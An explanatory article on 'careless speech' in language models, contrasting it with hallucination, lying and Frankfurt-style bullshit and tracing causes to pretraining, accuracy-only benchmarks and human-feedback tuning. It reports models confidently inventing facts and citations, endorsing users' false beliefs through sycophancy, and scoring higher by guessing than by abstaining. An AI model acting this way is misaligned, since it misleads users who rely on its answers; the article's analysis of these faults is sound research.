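# Careless speech in large language models: how it differs from hallucination and why it is harder to detect

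## What is careless speech?

Careless speech is text from a language model that a reader would reasonably take as factual but that is inaccurate, incomplete, one-sided or badly sourced, or fails to indicate uncertainty. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the term this meaning in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), published in Royal Society Open Science. Hyvönen had used it in 2018, in writing on post-truth politics, for speech that creates confusion and brings democratic debate to a halt. Wachter and colleagues left confusion and halted debate out of their definition because the companies that build language models presumably don't want to cause either. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) takes up the newer sense.

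### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions of the next word are largely random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until likely words receive high probabilities. "Right", "around" and "back" are all plausible endings here, so the model's choice among them is partly random, and the same question can get different answers.

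Word-by-word prediction doesn't check whether a sentence is true. A statement gets a high probability when it resembles the text the model learned from, whether it is true or false. Many chatbots now also search the web and pass the results to the model, which helps, but the model still predicts its answer word by word.

Developers then tune the model, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write sample answers and compare the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Raters can reward accuracy where they recognise it. But Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* that raters cannot judge truth beyond what they know, and on a hard question they may reward whichever answer sounds best. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* warns that outputs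 may be inaccurate or untruthful.

The resulting errors are usually called *hallucinations*, meaning fluent output that is false, invented or unsupported by the source the model was given. This is close to the definition in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and was free to decline. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

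### The definition

Careless speech covers more than this. Wachter and colleagues count a text as careless speech only if it meets one condition on its form and another on its content.

To meet the condition of form, a text must respond to a factual prompt and come across as true. "What year was President John F. Kennedy assassinated?" is plainly a factual prompt. On this account, "What is the best way to cook a steak?" is one too, because even a matter of taste calls for real cooking techniques. An answer comes across as true if an average user would reasonably read it as truthful, even if it doesn't claim to be authoritative. An answer that makes factual claims without any words of doubt normally meets this standard.

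Wachter and colleagues' threshold for careless speech depends on how the text itself reads, so a warning on the provider's website does not settle whether an answer is careless. In August 2023, for instance, ChatGPT carried a notice that it might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Wachter and colleagues consider such notices easy to miss. A general notice also applies equally to every answer, so it does not help readers decide which sentence to doubt.

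The condition of content is that the text has at least one of seven deficiencies:

1. Inaccuracy or invention: the answer contains a false or made-up statement, such as a disproven medical prejudice or an incorrect legal reference.
2. Unrepresentative sources: the answer relies mainly or only on one school of thought where several are well established, for example only on Western theories in philosophy.
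3. Incompleteness: the statements are correct, but context that the reader needs in order to interpret them is missing.
4. No sign of uncertainty: the wording gives no hint of doubt, even where the training data held few relevant sources or where the model's answers vary substantially over time.
5. No references: the answer makes factual claims and points to no source for them.
6. References not based on the cited text: the model assembles a bibliography from fragments of other bibliographies. Web addresses are especially unreliable, because the training data typically hold the text of a page without its address.
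7. Inaccurate summaries of sources: a model with access to a search engine finds a real document and misreports it.

An answer with no false sentences can still be incomplete, one-sided and unsourced, with no indication of uncertainty. The definition includes these faults because Wachter and colleagues follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in looking at how people establish truth claims by giving evidence, raising objections and answering them. An answer without evidence falls short of that standard even when it is right. The definition is otherwise neutral between theories of truth.

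This approach makes the category very wide. Because one deficiency is enough, an unsourced statement that Paris is the capital of France would count as careless speech if the definition is read literally. Wachter and colleagues are probably not concerned about such statements, and they accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a particular output is careless speech. But any estimate of how common careless speech is will depend heavily on which of the seven deficiencies are counted.

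### Some cases

In August 2023, Wachter and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 write a biography of one of the paper's lead authors in the style of a pirate. The biography gave the wrong birthplace, probably because the right one was not publicly accessible when OpenAI trained the model. The pirate voice is obviously playful, but a reader would still take the birthplace as fact, so the condition of form seems to hold.

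In their second, cruder case, from December 2023, they asked Bing's chat assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson was indicted. Johnson had never been indicted. Bing answered as if he had been, invented a political scandal and linked to an article in the Financial Times. The article was a general story about the recent troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, and the answer mixed up facts about the two men. The answer combines invention with an inaccurate summary of a source. It is also a hallucination by any definition (the paper uses the word in its caption), and a reader who follows British politics would probably catch it at once.

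The error about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is much easier to miss. In October 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in a summary of the law that processing personal data requires explicit consent. Consent is only one of several legal bases for processing. The mistake appears in an otherwise ordinary summary and probably matches what many people already assume about privacy law.

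Wachter and colleagues also quote a retired American judge, Herbert Dixon, who asked a chatbot about the ethical rules for judges. The chatbot attributed a passage to Rule 2.3 when the closest wording is in Rule 2.5(A), and it quoted a comment that appears under neither rule. Dixon was unsure whether to call these slips hallucinations, and the term "careless speech" is meant for roughly this kind of case.

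All four answers contain something false, but the definition does not require falsehood. In a constructed example, the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot when the GDPR allows a business to process its customers' personal data, and the chatbot replies: "A business may process personal data when the customer has given valid consent. Consent must be freely given, and the customer can withdraw it at any time." Both sentences are true, but the reply leaves out every other legal basis, including "legitimate interests", which OpenAI itself relies on for the personal information in its training data. The owner may well conclude that consent is always necessary, which is the same false belief that ChatGPT 3.5's summary could lead to. The reply is careless speech under the 2024 definition because it is incomplete and lacks references.

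### Incidental truth tellers

Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers", meaning that the models' true statements are a by-product of probability and human feedback rather than of any conception of truth or aim of telling it. Russell calls the apparent truthfulness of the outputs a "happy statistical accident" in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*.

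"Accident" here describes why an answer is true, not how often answers are true. A model could get 99 questions in 100 right and still be an incidental truth teller, if it did so because the right answers were also the most common ones in its training text. The label suggests where errors will fall, but not how many there will be. Models should do well on questions with one clear answer that appears often in the data, and worse where the answer is complex, disputed, recent or not the most common thing people have written.

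The mechanism Wachter and colleagues have in mind is *common token bias*, which means that a model is more likely to produce a string of text the more often it appears in the training data. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, either a word or part of one. The term comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, who used it more narrowly in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short tasks with a few worked examples or none. On fact questions, it often answered with a common name such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one. When it had to sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 picked a label correlated moderately (0.67) with how common the label was on the web.

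Zhao and colleagues could also correct for much of the bias. They gave the model an empty input such as "N/A", recorded which answers it still favoured, and rescaled its probabilities to cancel the preference. Correcting this bias, along with two biases that came from the prompt, raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. These results concern single words in short tasks. Wachter and colleagues extend the idea to whole claims and schools of thought, which is plausible, but the 2021 experiments do not establish it.

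*TruthfulQA* (2021) comes closer to what they need. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, are designed to measure how far models reproduce human falsehoods. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and its false answers often echoed popular misconceptions. Larger models were less truthful, as one would expect if fitting human text more closely also means reproducing more human mistakes.

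These models are old, however, and Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that RLHF and related tuning methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Wachter and colleagues partly allow for this by describing frequency as the predominant influence on a model's answers, alongside constraints that providers add. Still, explaining a current chatbot's answers by frequency alone seems too simple. That explanation is probably most useful for claims that no rater or developer has thought to correct.

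### Whose carelessness?

Wachter and colleagues use "careless" to describe the decisions of providers, since they consider care a human concept that nobody should attribute to a language model. Providers train models on text that no one has consistently checked for accuracy. They treat truthfulness as one measure of performance among many, alongside helpfulness, harmlessness, efficiency, profitability and customer adoption. They tune models with feedback from raters who tend to find assertive answers more believable, and they release products that answer questions on almost any topic with few signals of doubt.

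Because the concept places the fault with providers, it does not depend on whether a model can intend anything. Descriptions of model output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense do face that difficulty. Placing the fault with providers also gives a basis for the paper's proposal of a legal duty on them. This position is in some tension with Wachter and colleagues' claim that language models *inevitably* produce careless speech because of their design. If no provider could avoid it, "careless" seems a harsh word. The most sensible reading is that providers chose the design and chose to offer it to the public as a way to get questions answered, and that they could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. How far they could reduce it is an empirical question.

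### The claim about subtle errors

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the greatest risk comes from subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone. "Obvious hallucinations are not the primary epistemic risk", they wrote in 2023, and the 2024 paper repeats the sentence almost word for word. They expect RLHF to penalise obviously untrue statements. Users then find the system reliable on everything they can easily verify and stop questioning the rest.

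This is a reasonable hypothesis, but neither paper tests it. The evidence consists of individual outputs from 2023, and neither paper measures how often readers miss each kind of error. The two papers also leave it unclear who is supposed to be fooled. The 2024 article describes careless speech as containing inaccuracies that only an expert could detect, but elsewhere it describes subtle errors as convincing experts and non-experts alike. Expert review is a remedy if experts can detect the errors, but much less of one if the errors convince them too.

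The claim holds only if readers miss subtle errors more often than fabrications, and if the errors they miss are common or serious enough to do more damage overall. Many hallucinations are also hard to spot, and a fair comparison has to include them. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. All three sounded like real computer science dissertations, so a reader who did not know the answer would have had no reason to suspect them.

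## How does it differ from hallucination, lying and bullshit?

Checking an answer for hallucination means comparing it with the facts or with the document the model had to work from, whereas carelessness depends on the precautions taken to get the answer right and on how it is presented to the reader. Wachter and colleagues describe a careless speaker as someone who takes too few precautions, gets some things subtly wrong among many right ones, and presents opinion as fact. A pharmacist who looks up a dose in a reliable handbook and repeats a misprint has said something false despite taking reasonable care. A student who guesses a date in an exam and writes it down without hesitation has given a careless answer, even if the date is right.

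The two categories overlap a good deal. The 2024 definition includes invented facts, so a made-up court case in reply to a factual question is both a hallucination and careless speech. The definition doesn't require errors to be subtle, even though Wachter and colleagues contrast careless speech with "obvious hallucinations". Obviousness is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu give the example of ChatGPT claiming that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, which almost anyone would reject. The false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation are much less obvious errors.

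Wachter and colleagues also argue that careless speech, unlike hallucination or libel, does slow, collective damage to science, education and society, as errors spread and later models train on them. But a fabricated reference that nobody catches would spread in the same way, so this damage seems to depend on whether people notice an error, regardless of whether it is classed as careless speech or hallucination.

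### Kinds of hallucination

Bergstrom and Ogbunu trace the technical use of "hallucination" to 1980s work on language processing and image enhancement. Researchers now divide hallucinations in two main ways.

In tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a source text, hallucinations can be classified as intrinsic or extrinsic. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out. Suppose a company reports a 4% fall in sales without explaining it. A summary that gives a 4% rise contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that attributes the fall to a strike contains an extrinsic one. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, since there may really have been a strike.

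The other division, between *factuality* and *faithfulness*, suits general-purpose chatbots, which often answer without any source text. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or invent them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied material, or contradict another part of the same answer. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful, but it is still false if it presents the article's claims as fact.

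Neither division has an obvious place for a one-sided answer, a missing reference or a confident tone where the evidence is weak. Omissions are also hard to classify, because a summary that leaves out the main warning from a medicine leaflet may not contradict the leaflet or add anything to it. Careless speech therefore differs most from hallucination when every sentence in an answer is true.

### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

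The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in an essay of 1986, which became a short book in 2005. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, sets out his view as four conditions, following a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of her own statements.
2. She does not care what her audience comes to believe.
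3. She means to hide from the audience that she is bullshitting.
4. An act of bullshitting cannot also be a lie.

Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't need the audience to believe it as long as they think he is sincere. Wachter and colleagues quote other passages in which Frankfurt describes the bullshitter as trying to manipulate opinions and attitudes. This fits the second condition if the opinion he is trying to manipulate is the audience's opinion of him, not of the town.

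A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it. Frankfurt therefore considered bullshit the greater enemy of truth, though he held that it need not be false. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily deceives people about his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to when he speaks.

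Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it *hard* bullshit if it is also intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as in Frankfurt's third condition, and *soft* bullshit if it is not. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, says that Frankfurt himself sometimes seems to favour the hard version and sometimes the soft.

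They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, it intends to produce convincing, humanlike text. They are less sure about hard bullshit, which would require treating ChatGPT's function of imitating a human speaker as something like an intention to deceive.

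On this view, a true answer is also bullshit, because the same process produces true and false answers. For the same reason, Hicks and colleagues dislike the term "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. In their view, a model never tries to represent the world.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. They find "confabulation", the medical term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection, closer than "hallucination" to what models do. But medicine uses both words for malfunctions, and ChatGPT works as its designers intended when it makes up a plausible answer. They accept that bullshit requires an intention, but the intention can be the designer's. On their account, algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade without taking care to maximise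 truth or logical consistency. This is close to careless speech, since they blame people for a lack of care and leave open what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

### Replies to the bullshit argument

Fisher broadly agrees that language models resemble bullshitters but doubts that Frankfurt's concept applies to them so easily. Hicks and colleagues treat indifference as the mere absence of an attitude, though one could insist that it is itself an attitude. Fisher accepts their view for the sake of argument but objects that a thing without intentions may not be a speaker at all. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, and stones on a beach can form the word "hi" by chance, but neither has said anything, so neither can be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

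Her solution is a definition that makes no reference to mental states. A system engages in *mindless bullshitting* when it answers a factual prompt with a claim that it has not first assessed as true or false. Plain next-word prediction has no procedure for making that assessment. A model has one if it compares its draft with outside sources or passes a calculation to dedicated software. Such a model is not bullshitting even if its sources are poor and its answer is wrong, just as a person who honestly repeats a false belief is not a bullshitter.

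Fisher's test is clear in principle but hard for an ordinary user to apply. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident she had never heard of. ChatGPT described one set in the summer of 1992, with amused onlookers and a soaked but good-natured Major. A month later it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers, but she adds that other users still got false stories from the same or similar prompts. A user who sees only the answer can't tell whether it was checked. The 2024 definition of careless speech is easier to apply because most of the deficiencies it lists show up when someone compares the answer with good sources.

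Routledge (2025) replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that Frankfurt's concern was moral, and that his bullshitter disregards truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive. Without that motive, indifference to truth isn't enough to count as bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but we wouldn't call that bullshit. Chatbots have biases, some of which reflect their owners' politics, but they have no motives of their own that threaten truth.

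Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, a model predicts probable words, but the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well a model tracks truth in this indirect way depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

The actor is a weak comparison for factual questions, because a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants facts. Routledge's point about motives also does not refute Bergstrom and Ogbunu's version, since companies do have motives. The compass comparison is better, and it shows why "indifferent" is too strong a word for a model that reliably completes well-documented facts. It is still limited, because navigators know where the magnetic poles make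 a compass unreliable, but users often cannot tell from a model's answers where sparse training text has made them less reliable.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, the academic article behind the essay, finds that Fisher and other critics had not fully engaged with Hicks and colleagues' argument on its own terms. That criticism seems fair for Fisher's paper, which changes the definition. Routledge also objects to the word's practical effects, presenting evidence that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it gets in the way of teaching students to question what a chatbot tells them. A label that covers every output doesn't help them decide which ones to question. He prefers names for particular faults, and suggests "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanation and "botlicking" for sycophancy. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large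 language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, likewise treats it as an open question when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea.

In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) would drop the terms hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting. They class all three as "mental metaphors", borrowed from human perception, thought and action, and argue that none helps anyone understand chatbots' factual mistakes.

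### Why Wachter and colleagues chose another word

Wachter and colleagues call Frankfurt's concept of bullshit a helpful starting point and accept that in theory it describes a model with no fine-tuning, human feedback or guardrails. They reject it for the models people actually use because Frankfurt's bullshitter, as they read him, wants only to convince. Providers constrain these models for legal, social and other reasons, and some of those constraints concern truth. If a provider has tuned a model partly towards accurate answers, the model's output is not *solely* bullshit.

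This answers Hicks and colleagues much better as an argument about the provider's concern for truth than as one about the model's. It is incomplete as an argument about the model because they already allow that good bullshit often contains some truth, and tuning could raise a model's accuracy without giving it any way to assess a claim. A company that pays raters to prefer correct answers, however, has shown some concern for truth, though the constraints that Wachter and colleagues list also include sycophancy and assertiveness, which can work against that concern. The remaining question is whether the company does enough, and if it does too little, "careless" describes it better than "indifferent".

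Wachter and colleagues chose Hyvönen's term "careless speech". They explain that he meant speech "free from care", both for truth and for the world that citizens share. The idea of a shared world comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used "world" to mean the common space in which people can see the same things and disagree about them meaningfully. Hyvönen treats careless speech as the opposite of Michel Foucault's "fearless speech", the courage to tell the truth in the face of danger.

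Hyvönen compared careless speech with Frankfurt's bullshit and found both indifferent to truth. But he took bullshit to be carefully crafted and persuasive, like the language of advertising, whereas careless speech leaves listeners unsure whether the speaker means it. By that comparison, a chatbot's polished answer looks much more like bullshit than careless speech. Wachter and colleagues mainly keep Hyvönen's worry about the erosion of shared truths.

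### Five cases

The five constructed cases below are all answers to factual questions, and each answer comes without any words of doubt.

| Case | Hallucination? | Careless speech (2024 definition)? | Lie? | Bullshit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere report of a wrong belief | Yes, because it is false | Yes: inaccurate | No | Disputed |
| A fabricated citation | Yes | Yes: invented | Not normally | Disputed |
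| A true answer that omits a serious risk | Normally no | Yes: incomplete | No, but possibly paltering | Disputed |
| An unsupported guess that happens to be right | Depends on the definition | Yes: no sign of uncertainty | No | Disputed |
| A deliberate lie | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Yes | No, on Frankfurt's account |

**A sincere report of a wrong belief.** Suppose a model's training text often repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, so the model assigns the claim a high probability and states it as fact. The answer is sincere in the limited sense that it matches the model's internal belief, a match the Bullshit Index tries to measure. Hicks and colleagues would still call it bullshit, since they apply the word to everything ChatGPT produces. For Fisher, whether it is bullshit depends on whether anything checked the claim before the user saw it.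 If the model looked it up on a bad website, the answer is an honest mistake. Either way, it is careless speech, because the 2024 definition counts any factual inaccuracy.

**A fabricated citation.** A user asks for evidence and gets a reference to a journal article that doesn't exist. Nearly everyone who uses the word "hallucination" would use it here, and the reference meets the 2024 definition because it is invented. It would be a lie only if the system internally represented the article as non-existent and meant the user to believe it existed. Fisher would call an unchecked reference bullshit. Routledge would not, because the system has no motive, and Pantsar and Fabry would reject both "hallucination" and "bullshit".

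**A true answer that omits a serious risk.** A user who mentions taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen helps with headaches. The chatbot replies that it does and gives the usual dose. Both statements are true, but the reply omits that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. If a company had set up the chatbot to hide the risk, the reply would be *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements. Otherwise, "careless" is the only one of these words that clearly fits. A system could check each sentence against a medical reference, pass Fisher's test and still send this reply.

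**An unsupported guess can be right.** The model that gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday might have guessed the right one on a fourth try. People who define hallucination as false output would not count that answer. Those who include unsupported output might, particularly if the model was working from a document that didn't mention the date. Hicks and colleagues write in Scientific American that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true. Routledge's compass helps little here, because a rarely mentioned birthday leaves few patterns for a model to follow. The answer is careless because the model presents a guess as knowledge.

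If a phone company instructs its chatbot to tell customers that no cheaper plan exists, although the price list in the chatbot's instructions includes one, the company is lying through the chatbot. Whether the chatbot is lying too depends on whether it can intend to deceive. Fisher imagines a model that assesses its outputs and releases only the false ones, and suggests that it would be doing something like lying, not bullshitting. Frankfurt's fourth condition gives the same result, though Fisher notes that philosophers have offered counterexamples to all four of Frankfurt's conditions.

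Under a literal reading of the 2024 definition, the phone company's lie is careless speech because it is inaccurate. This is odd, because the company knew the truth and took care to conceal it. Wachter and colleagues probably don't want to include deliberate lies, since they distinguish careless speech from disinformation, but their two conditions don't exclude such lies.

### Objections to the term

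All five cases count as careless speech, which supports the complaint that the term covers almost any imperfect answer. Every answer leaves something out, and most could cite more sources or express more doubt. But Wachter and colleagues set some limits. The condition of form excludes answers that an average user wouldn't take as fact. Their account of incompleteness mentions "vital context" that helps readers interpret an answer correctly, which suggests that trivial omissions don't count. The deficiency concerning sources applies especially where it is well established that several views exist.

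They also concede that careless speech is "not an objective concept", and say they aim instead to describe the kind of speech that current models produce because of their design. This concession does little harm to a critique of that design. It matters more for anyone who wants to count or penalise careless answers, because two competent reviewers could classify the same answer differently without either being wrong. One fix would be to count only flaws that would probably change what a reasonable reader believes or does. The ibuprofen answer would then count as careless, but an unsourced statement that Paris is the capital of France would not. Reviewers would still need subject knowledge to apply the rule, and some disagreement would remain.

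Another complaint is that "careless" treats a machine as a person, much as "hallucination" does. Wachter and colleagues reply that the carelessness lies in providers' decisions. They cite the political theorist Joan Tronto, who has examined care as a feature of human relationships that creates moral duties. Their reply answers the complaint about as well as Bergstrom and Ogbunu's appeal to designers does.

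It also creates a mismatch, because carelessness would then be a fault in the provider's conduct, while the seven deficiencies are mostly features of the answer. Two companies could release models that give the same wrong date, one after years of careful testing and the other after none, and the 2024 definition would treat the two answers alike. An answer that meets the definition is therefore evidence that a provider may have been careless, but someone would still have to examine the provider's conduct, such as how it chose its training data and tested the model.

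## Why do language models produce it?

In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), Alansari and Luqman trace hallucinations to six stages of a model's development: data collection, architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, and inference, when the finished model answers users. Pretraining, evaluation, and fine-tuning on human feedback probably matter most for careless speech, and they account for different faults.

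### Pretraining and facts without a pattern

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in text, and false statements in that text cause some of its errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would still make errors if every training sentence were true, because some facts, such as birthdays, are essentially random, unlike spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn. Similarly, a program can learn to sort photos into cats and dogs, but no amount of training would let it determine a pet's birthday from a photo.

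Their proof connects writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns each statement a probability. A statement counts as accepted if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when it generates text obeys this bound:

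error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

Two kinds of mistake on the quiz lead to errors in a model's writing. If the model classifies a false statement as true, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it classifies true statements as false, the probability they should have received is spread over statements below the threshold. There are few true statements, and each one below the threshold has very little probability, so most of the probability below the threshold must fall on false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half the quiz.

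Suppose a model has learned that people answer birthday questions with a date, but has never seen one particular person's birthday. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date in the quiz. Half of the quiz answers are valid, so its quiz error rate is 50%. There are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and δ is zero, so the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The true error rate for a random guess is 364/365, or 99.7%.

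The theorem assumes error-free training text, which is unrealistic, but real text would probably cause more errors. The bound is useful only where wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. It is uninformative for yes-or-no questions, and Kalai and colleagues use a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The bound also requires δ to be small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster would meet a similar standard if her average forecast chance of rain matched how often it rained. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions by rescaling that probability. Later training may not keep δ small. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies more directly to *base models*, which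 have had only pretraining, than to the chatbots people use.

### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a base model should err. They use the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements. Of these, 20 million concern people whose birthday appears once, and the other 80 million concern people whose birthdays appear repeatedly. The singleton rate is 20%. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate on birthday questions is then at least:

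singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. Here the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so the bound is about 18% minus δ. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, they come to about 12 points, and the bound drops below 8%. So the simple version, in which a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, holds only approximately, for very large datasets.

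The model could have memorised every birthday mentioned only once, but these birthdays still matter because they indicate how much it has never seen. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) calls this the missing mass, the probability that a new example would not be in the training sample. If a fifth of the statements in the sample concern people mentioned only once, about a fifth of new statements will probably concern people not in the sample. This way of estimating the missing mass goes back to Alan Turing.

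The error rate is also an average over questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text. People who ask mainly about Einstein will see far fewer errors than people who ask about their neighbours.

The result extends a 2024 bound by Kalai and Vempala that did not account for prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the older bound stops giving a useful limit once the training text is large enough, and that Kalai and Vempala avoided this only by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities are. The exact percentages depend on such assumptions, but the prediction that models will do worse on rare, patternless facts than on common ones seems much safer.

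Some errors come from how models process text rather than from missing facts. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in tokens such as "EEP", so they have no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

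### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers can train a base model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models give them little reason to. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would average 10 points and give about 90 false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

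"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contains hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

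In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in four newer models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced false answers in all four models but also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who adopted the method would therefore score lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

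These results show that the incentive exists, but not how many of today's errors it causes. A benchmark affects a model only through developers, who choose data, methods and model versions with scores in mind. Developers can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and their explanation spreads responsibility across the field. But a company that optimises for accuracy while ignoring false answers is also making the kind of decision Wachter and colleagues call careless.

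### Human feedback

The evidence that raters reward a confident tone is older and more limited than its frequent citation might suggest. In 2024, Wachter and colleagues cited experiments in which raters found assertive answers more believable and preferred answers that matched their prior beliefs, whether or not the answers were factual. They added that researchers still needed to establish how strong and general these effects were.

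Some later work repeats the finding about confidence without testing it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and that training on this preference makes models habitually assertive, but it takes the claim about raters from earlier studies. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds the preference into training by rewarding words such as "definitely" and "no doubt". This can show how the reward affects a model, but not whether real raters reward such words.

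The evidence on agreement is better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a preference for agreement among raters could end up in a model's answers. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case, each answer's new probability is proportional to:

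old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model endorses it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. If the reward model scores endorsement one point higher, training with β = 1 raises endorsement to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If the reward model scores correction higher, the same training reduces endorsement. A model that almost never endorses the belief before training changes very little.

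Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others.

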